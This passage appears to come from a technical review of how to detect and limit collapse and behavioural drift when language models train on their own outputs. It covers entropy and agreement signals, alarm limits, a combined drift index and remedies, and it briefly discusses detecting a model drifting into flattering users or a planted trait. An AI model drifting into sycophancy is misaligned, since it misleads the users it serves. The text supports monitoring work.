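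The forecasts rank questions well, but their exact values are less reliable. A calibration slope of 1 means that forecasts are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The slope was about 0.8 for the two smaller models and 1.56 for the 7B model, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

One test of 0.95 as a threshold for lock-in is whether another answer later overtakes the winner. This happened on none of the 1,792 questions that reached the threshold in the question sets where training continued for 300 steps. If the questions were independent, the rule of three would put the reversal rate below about 0.17%, but questions in the same set shared weights, so the true bound is looser. The result also applies only to further training of the same kind.

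A probability of 0.95 confirms lock-in but signals it late. In a simulated example with two close leaders, 90% of runs had their last change of leader long before the typical run reached lock-in. The formula can give a useful warning at the start by identifying the questions whose outcome is still open.

Training many questions together makes the initially leading answer less likely to win. In sets of 64 questions, it won on 68% of them, close to the 67% that the simulations predicted. Without shared training, it would have won on 83%. A forecast that treats each question separately would therefore overstate how often the leading answer wins.

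All of these tests used single-letter answers, with no KL penalty, no clipping and no reasoning before the answer. Hwang and colleagues leave free-form answers and long reasoning as open questions. A check before training found that the two leading letters might not stay ahead in up to 14% of the evaluated runs, depending on the setting. When three or more letters started close together in these runs, a third letter won 31% to 61% of the time, an outcome the formula can't represent.

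### Less variety now, lower accuracy later

A loss of variety in one round can also limit what the model learns in the next. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search tool by alternating GRPO with self-distillation. They saved a checkpoint every 20 steps during the second self-distillation stage of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then started an otherwise identical GRPO round from each one. In the table, accuracy is the share of answers to validation questions that match exactly, and the counts come from five sampled attempts per question.

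| Step | Entropy relative to step 0 | Different attempts out of five | Questions with at least one correct attempt | Accuracy now | Accuracy after the next GRPO round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.31 | 69% | 42.9% | not reported |
| 20 | 0.95 | 4.18 | 70% | 43.1% | 43.4% |
| 40 | 0.91 | 4.02 | 71% | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| 60 | 0.86 | 3.84 | 71% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| 80 | 0.78 | 3.46 | 70% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
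| 100 | 0.69 | 3.02 | 68% | 43.8% | 43.2% |

Current accuracy rises throughout, so it gives no warning. Pass@5, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in five attempts, barely changes. Entropy and the number of different attempts both fall by about 30%, and the two most sharpened checkpoints lead to worse results after the next round. The last checkpoint scores 43.8% before GRPO and 43.2% after it.

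The number of different first search queries also fell, from 3.72 to 2.44 out of five. This is closer to a measure of behaviour than most evidence on entropy, because a query is an action that affects the rest of the attempt. However, two wordings of the same query count as different.

Entropy fell from the first step, but the next round's result kept improving until step 60, so a fall in entropy was not a warning in itself. Only a fall of more than about 15% went with a worse result. That threshold comes from one stage of one model, and the later results differ by at most half a percentage point. Liang and colleagues started the next round from several checkpoints, so their experiment, unlike most of the others, tested what each level of entropy led to instead of comparing two curves from one run. Other things also changed between the checkpoints, so falling entropy may accompany the problem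 without causing it.

### Signals that arrive with the collapse

Some indicators change clearly, but too late to serve as warnings. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 competition problems. Test accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did when the reward was based on correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. The model's agreement with itself and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped at about the same time as the fall.

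Reading the outputs showed that, after the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A team that tracked only token entropy might have mistaken its rise for a recovery.

He and colleagues saw a similar divergence in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on about 17,000 problems. The majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell on three sets of competition problems. Reward accuracy, or how well the model's own rewards match the true ones, also fell. Token entropy fell faster than in training with correct answers, even early on, when the two methods performed about equally well. Entropy therefore fell both while the model was improving and later as it got worse.

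High agreement can also be harmless. When He and colleagues trained the same model on only 32 problems, the majority-vote reward rose to nearly 1, but the true reward stayed high and none of the three seeds collapsed, whereas all three collapsed with 512 problems. A warning based on agreement alone would have triggered in both cases. KL divergence distinguished them better, since after 600 steps it was about twice as high with 512 problems as with 32.

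He and colleagues also define a "model collapse step", the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven base models, it ranged from 34 to 383 steps. Models that collapsed later generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, so a short majority-vote run can help predict whether a model is worth training. The collapse step comes too late to give early warning within the majority-vote run, because almost every reward is wrong by then. They also say the indicator needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them.

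How often a team measures can matter as much as what it measures. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write code, using test results as the reward. Training ran in blocks of 20 steps. Within a block, performance rose and then fell suddenly, typically from about step 17. A check at the end of each block came too late to give warning, because the final checkpoint was already damaged. Self-training with many steps per round can fail in the same way, so it is worth saving a few checkpoints within each round.

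### Why majority votes can be wrong and still help

Agreement on wrong answers may not damage a model as soon as the evidence from majority-vote training might suggest. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the weight updates from majority-vote rewards with those from correct answers, using the same responses from five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After a correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error.

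The proposed explanation is that wrong votes largely cancel. Each update sums contributions from many prompts, and a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. When errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of prompts, while the shared signal from correct votes grows in proportion to that number. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 usable prompts had a wrong majority answer, but to a first approximation the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

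The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the correct labels without changing the direction of the update. When they instead reversed the same share of labels by choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the direction changed a lot. Errors that favour the same kind of response on every prompt add up instead of cancelling.

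This result is compatible with the lock-in law and the evidence of later collapse. Hwang and colleagues mostly trained on one question at a time, so there were no other prompts to cancel an error. Wilson and colleagues compared single updates and measured how errors line up in the base model and at steps 10 and 20, whereas He and colleagues' seven models took between 34 and 383 steps to collapse. Over that time, small differences in direction could accumulate, or the errors could become more alike as the model changes. Training with correct answers still finished ahead in Wilson and colleagues' runs.

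A falling flip rate or rising agreement early in training is weak evidence of harm when batches are large and varied. These signals are more worrying when a loop reuses the same few prompts many times, at least for the answers to those prompts. They are also more worrying when the model's errors have something in common.

### From answers to dispositions

These studies test signals against perplexity, accuracy or the choice of an answer. None tests whether a signal predicts a change in a disposition such as caution or sycophancy, so any estimate of lead time for dispositions is a guess for now.

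Findings from self-training on mathematics may not hold for dispositions. In Roe and colleagues' preference-training runs, the branching factor rose while a planted trait grew, so monitoring for a fall in token entropy would not have detected the change. Errors may also fail to cancel out. Wrong answers to different mathematics problems have little in common, but a disposition such as caution can affect responses in the same way on many prompts. If a majority vote rewards caution on most of them, the updates may well add up, as they did when Wilson and colleagues reversed labels by a shared rule.

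Forced-choice tests most closely match the lock-in experiments because both measure the probability of a single letter. A natural first test of whether the law applies to dispositions would be a self-training loop that rewards the majority choice between a cautious and a risky option. Free-form advice would be much harder to test because the theory cannot yet treat hundreds of wordings as one behaviour.

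In a convincing test, researchers would also set the thresholds for the alarm and the visible event before looking at the results. For example, the alarm could be a 20% fall in category entropy, and the event could be the first round in which half of the anchor prompts are near-deterministic. Category entropy partly measures the same change as that event, so token entropy and the number of changed labels should be tested the same way. Researchers could choose the thresholds on a few pilot chains, then apply them to new chains, including control chains trained on human text to count false alarms. They would need more than a handful of chains, because even if the alarm comes first in five out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

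## Deciding whether to continue, change or stop training

None of the early-warning signals has a ready-made threshold, so a team has to set its own alarm and decision limits before the first self-training round. An alarm limit is based on data and marks a change too large to be measurement noise. A decision limit depends on what the model is for and marks a result the team won't accept, such as a behaviour that has become near-deterministic on a quarter of the anchor prompts.

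### Setting alarm limits

The first step is to measure round 0 about ten times, with new seeds and the standard number of samples, and calculate the average and standard deviation of each measure. Factories traditionally investigate when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from the average. According to *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a paper on process control, this rule has a false-alarm probability of about 0.27% per check, or about 7 in a million for two alarms in a row. Over the 200 checks in the earlier example (20 traits, ten rounds), the chance of at least one false alarm is about 42% if the checks are independent. Waiting until a measure crosses its limit two rounds in a row removes almost all false alarms but delays the warning by one round.

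These probabilities hold only if you know the true average and standard deviation. With only ten measurements of round 0, the three-deviation rule gives a false alarm in about 1.9% of checks. To keep the rate at 0.27%, you need a limit of 4.3 standard deviations with ten measurements, or 3.3 with thirty. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) handles this problem by resampling both the baseline data and the new data, so that the limits account for the uncertainty in both.

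Repeated measurements of round 0 capture only measurement noise, so the team also needs the control runs on human text described earlier. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias, includes a human-only control alongside a re-initialised loop. The control should run for as many rounds as the planned loop and start each round from the same kind of checkpoint as the loop does. If the control crosses the alarm limits, the team can widen the limits or compare the loop with the control at the same round.

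*KAISEN* (2026) compares alarm limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations for monitoring clinical risk models. The widest limit gave no false alarms in one group of patients, but the paper warns that such a wide limit can leave a degraded model in use for longer. It recommends choosing a target false-alarm rate before calibrating the limit on data from the relevant population. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found a similar trade-off with the Bonferroni correction, which reduced false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive.

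Limits also transfer badly between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A rule that added up small deviations detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A simple threshold on another measure detected 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but gave false alarms in 6 of 12 stable conversations on Llama and 3 of 12 on Gemma.

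A training loop with no planned end has no fixed number of checks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrived, and the test gave a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. You start with one unit of money and bet on each new score that a change has occurred, setting each stake from earlier scores only. You raise an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%, however often you check.

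Li uses the same method to check the judge, which rescores a fixed set of human-labelled responses. Replacing one Gemini model with another changed the average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 labelled responses and one rescoring for every 20 new responses, the method detected this change in 4 of 60 simulated streams. With 200 labelled responses and one rescoring for every five new ones, it detected the change in all 60. A few dozen labelled responses can therefore be enough to detect a large change in the judge, but are often too few to detect a subtle one.

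### Reading several measures together

A single measure outside its limits rarely shows what has changed. The next table gives likely readings for some common combinations.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy falls, behaviour is stable | The wording has narrowed, or a behavioural change is still too small to detect | Category entropy within prompts, and minority coverage at a small k |
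| Diversity rises and a trait rises | The trait is growing in varied wording, or the text is becoming incoherent | The trait's rate on each prompt, and a sample of responses |
| Pass@k is flat, correct answers are less varied | The model solves the same problems in fewer ways | The number of different solutions among equal numbers of correct responses |
| Average behaviour is stable, prompts polarise | The behaviour has sharpened in opposite directions on different prompts | A histogram of rates by prompt, and a second training chain to test for random drift |
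| Every measure jumps in one round | The sampler, judge or software may have changed | Round 0 again, with the current setup |

Whatever the pattern, the first step is to confirm it with new samples from both round 0 and the latest checkpoint.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a team runs a continual preference-training loop on an 8-billion-parameter model and wants to know whether the model's advice about risky decisions is becoming rigid. In each round, the model responds twice to each of 400 anchor prompts, and a judge labels each response as cautious or not cautious. A pair is split if its two labels differ, and the share of split pairs falls as behaviour sharpens within prompts.

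Across ten measurements of round 0, the number of split pairs averages 168 (standard deviation 9.5), and the number of cautious responses averages 480 out of 800 (standard deviation 13). The team sets its limits at 4.3 standard deviations from these averages, so the alarm goes off at 127 or fewer split pairs, or 209 or more, and at 424 or fewer cautious responses, or 536 or more. In two control chains trained on human text, the number of split pairs stays between 155 and 176 for four rounds, so the team keeps these limits. If an alarm is confirmed, the team will end the loop and return to the last checkpoint whose 95% interval includes the round-0 average.

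| Round | Both cautious | Split | Neither cautious | Cautious responses | Split pairs, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average of ten) | 156 | 168 | 76 | 60.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 164 | 156 | 80 | 60.5% | 39.0% (34.3% to 43.9%) |
| 2 | 167 | 143 | 90 | 59.6% | 35.8% (31.2% to 40.6%) |
| 3 | 178 | 130 | 92 | 60.8% | 32.5% (28.1% to 37.2%) |
| 4 | 188 | 113 | 99 | 61.1% | 28.3% (24.1% to 32.9%) |

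The alarm goes off in round 4, at 113 split pairs. The share of cautious responses has hardly changed, so the average alone would not have shown that the model's behaviour has polarised between prompts. The model now gives two cautious responses on 188 prompts, up from 156, and two incautious responses on 99, up from 76.

The intervals for rounds 2 and 3 already exclude 42.0%, but a 95% interval is too narrow to use as an alarm limit when there are repeated checks. With two measures and four rounds, it would give a false alarm in about a third of stable loops. With thirty measurements of round 0 instead of ten, the limit would have been 136 split pairs, and round 3 would have triggered the alarm.

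The team draws new responses from both checkpoints and finds 171 split pairs at round 0 and 110 at round 4. The judge agrees with human labels equally often on responses from the two rounds. These results confirm the alarm, so the team ends the loop and returns to round 1. Running the same loop again would probably have the same result, so in the next attempt half of the training data is human-written advice. Two responses per prompt are too few to tell which prompts have become near-deterministic, so the team draws 60 more for each of 30 prompts on which both responses were incautious. It chooses these prompts because users are least likely to get a warning on them.

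### A combined score: SAHOO

A single score is easier to act on than several. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four comparisons between a model's current responses and a baseline.

| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Embeddings of the current and baseline responses | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The distribution of recent embeddings with the baseline distribution | 0.29 |
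| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Frequencies of tokens | 0.12 |

Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from responses that people had labelled as drifted or not, and chose the threshold that best matched those labels. The process stops if the index goes above 0.44.

These weights limit what the index can detect. The semantic component runs from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible semantic change adds only 0.38, which isn't enough to cross the threshold alone. A complete reversal of the model's advice might add very little, because embeddings can miss a "not". The index also measures distance from a baseline response rather than how much the model's responses have narrowed. If a model began to repeat its baseline response every time, the semantic, structural and lexical components would all be zero, so complete sharpening would look like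 stability.

The experiments also probably didn't involve self-training. In the paper's notation, each cycle produces a new model, but the method puts feedback and penalties for breaking constraints into an "improvement prompt" for the next cycle, and the paper describes no update to the weights. The results therefore seem to show Qwen3-8B revising its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. They don't test whether the index can track a model through rounds of training.

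The reported results conflict as well. The paper reports in one passage that 27.5% of tasks converged but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%, the figure it reports in another passage. A figure caption gives the share that did not converge as 72.5%. The paper also reports 3,780 cycles, or 20 per task, although tasks were supposed to stop when they converged, after about eight cycles on average. It gives the size of the calibration set as 18 tasks in one place and six in another. This evidence does not justify other teams using the 0.44 threshold, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that their thresholds are likely to fail in a new domain without recalibration.

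### Using less generated text

The simplest remedy that researchers have tested in training loops is to use less generated text. Zhang built a regulator that does this automatically as entropy falls. It divides the latest entropy by the starting entropy, squares the result, and multiplies the planned share of generated text by that value, or by 0.2 if the value is lower. For example, if entropy is at 70% of its starting value, a planned share of 100% becomes 49%. The table shows the results for the small TinyStories model.

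| Condition | Average share of generated text | Final entropy | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.89 | 0.317 | 189 million |
| Regulator | 0.27 | 2.104 | 11.91 |
| Regulator's values in random order | 0.29 | 2.057 | 11.56 |
| Fixed share, chosen afterwards | 0.27 | 2.105 | 10.94 |
| Fixed share of one half | 0.50 | 2.140 | 13.72 |

All four interventions prevented collapse, but the regulator did no better than the same kind of schedule in random order, and slightly worse than a fixed share of generated text equal to the regulator's average. The benefit seems to come from using less generated text rather than from responding to entropy. Zhang points out that a team couldn't know the best fixed share in advance, and argues that a regulator would be more useful when conditions change, though the experiment didn't test this. Zhang also says that the regulator needs no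 continuing supply of real data beyond a fixed anchor set, but generated text made up only 27% of the mix, and the other 73% was apparently original text.

In single runs with GPT-2, perplexity after ten generations was 208.0 without intervention, 29.7 with 10% real text and 21.0 with the regulator. An early fall in entropy would have set off a false alarm in the run with 10% real text, but entropy recovered from 1.69 at generation 2 to 2.21 at generation 10, so the alarm would have cleared without any further change to the loop.

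Zhang also tested how hard it is to repair a model after it has begun to collapse, using four checkpoints from one TinyStories run. Each repair involved further training on generated text mixed with a little real text. The table gives the perplexity after each repair.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
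| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

The weakest repair left the generation-8 checkpoint with about twice the perplexity of the generation-4 checkpoint, while the strongest brought all four checkpoints to similar perplexity. Later checkpoints needed more real text or more training, but the experiment increased both together, so it's unclear which mattered. Because later checkpoints are harder to repair, it makes sense to act promptly on a confirmed alarm.

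### Protecting minority answers

Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, a method for majority-vote training that uses the flip rate to intervene. While a problem's majority answer is still changing, it reduces the reward for agreeing with that answer and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Later, it skips some updates on problems where answers once competed but one now dominates.

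With TTRL-Guard, the share of problems that got worse during training fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although the paper elsewhere gives 53.8% for ordinary majority-vote training. Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. A competing method, SCOPE, reached 61.7%, but Lin and colleagues report that it did so by improving problems the model could already solve, not by preventing the others from getting worse. A team that chose between the two methods on pass@1 would therefore have chosen SCOPE, even though it did more damage that pass@1 doesn't show. The problems that still got worse under TTRL-Guard lost an average of 75 points of accuracy, compared with 63 points under ordinary training.

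Lin and colleagues say the method works best when initial pass@1 is roughly 30% to 70%, and that settings tuned on one dataset can reduce performance on another. The quarter-vote rule also limits the method for teams that want to protect a minority behaviour, which needs 16 votes out of 64 responses to be rewarded. In the earlier squaring example, the minority behaviour's probability falls from 31% to 16% between rounds 1 and 2, after which it would usually get no reward.

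### Filtering by text entropy

Mitchell ran a loop in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents per round and trained on 40 of them. When Mitchell chose the 40 with the highest text entropy rate, the rate after six rounds was 1.43 bits per word, compared with 0.79 when the 40 were chosen at random. The documents also had 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary.

Choosing documents by token entropy didn't significantly improve phrase variety or vocabulary. After one round of training, the standard deviation of token entropy across documents had fallen from 2.17 to 0.13, so the filter had little variation to select on. Choosing the documents with the fewest repeated four-word sequences didn't help either, even though repetition was the main symptom. A filter can therefore fail to reduce a symptom over several rounds even when it targets that symptom directly.

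The text-entropy filter didn't protect the model's abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from 72.9% to about 65% with random selection and with both entropy filters. Mitchell ran one chain for each condition on this model and calculated significance across documents, so the p-values don't measure how much the results would vary between chains. But a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model found a difference in the same direction, with final rates of 2.91 and 2.12 bits per word.

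### When the measurements recover

These experiments judged their remedies mainly by perplexity, accuracy or variety of text. None tested whether the remedy removed an unwanted disposition, and a model can regain diversity while keeping the disposition. Suppose a model flatters users in 95% of its responses, always using one of ten stock phrases. Adding human text to its training data might teach it hundreds of new phrases. Token entropy, distinct-n and embedding distance could then all return to their round-0 values while the model still flattered users in 95% of its responses. Variety of wording and a trait can even increase together, as in Roe and colleagues' preference runs.

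Category entropy can't show that a disposition is gone either, because it doesn't depend on which behaviour is more common. If a remedy reduces flattery from 95% to 50% of responses, category entropy rises from 0.29 bits to its maximum of 1 bit, but half of the responses still flatter the user. A team therefore has to measure how often the behaviour occurs, on both the anchor prompts and newly written ones. Restarting from the original weights mostly stopped traits from growing in preference training, but it doesn't remove a disposition that the original model already had.

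Using a measure to control training also makes it less useful as a warning. Zhang's regulator and the fixed share ended with almost identical entropy, but their perplexities were 11.91 and 10.94. Once a regulator is keeping entropy up, steady entropy mainly shows that the regulator is working. TTRL-Guard reduces the early peak in flip rate, so a warning threshold based on ordinary runs does not mean the same thing in runs that use it. In the text-entropy experiment, the measure used for selection was 81% higher than with random selection and vocabulary was 30% larger, but accuracy was no better.

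The same problem can arise even when a team uses a measure only to choose between versions of a loop. If five versions are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Measuring the chosen version again removes this error, but not the gradual fitting to the test prompts described earlier.

The team should reserve at least one behavioural test that it never uses to filter data, regulate the mix or choose a design. After adding a remedy, it should also repeat the control runs with that remedy and set new alarm limits from the results.
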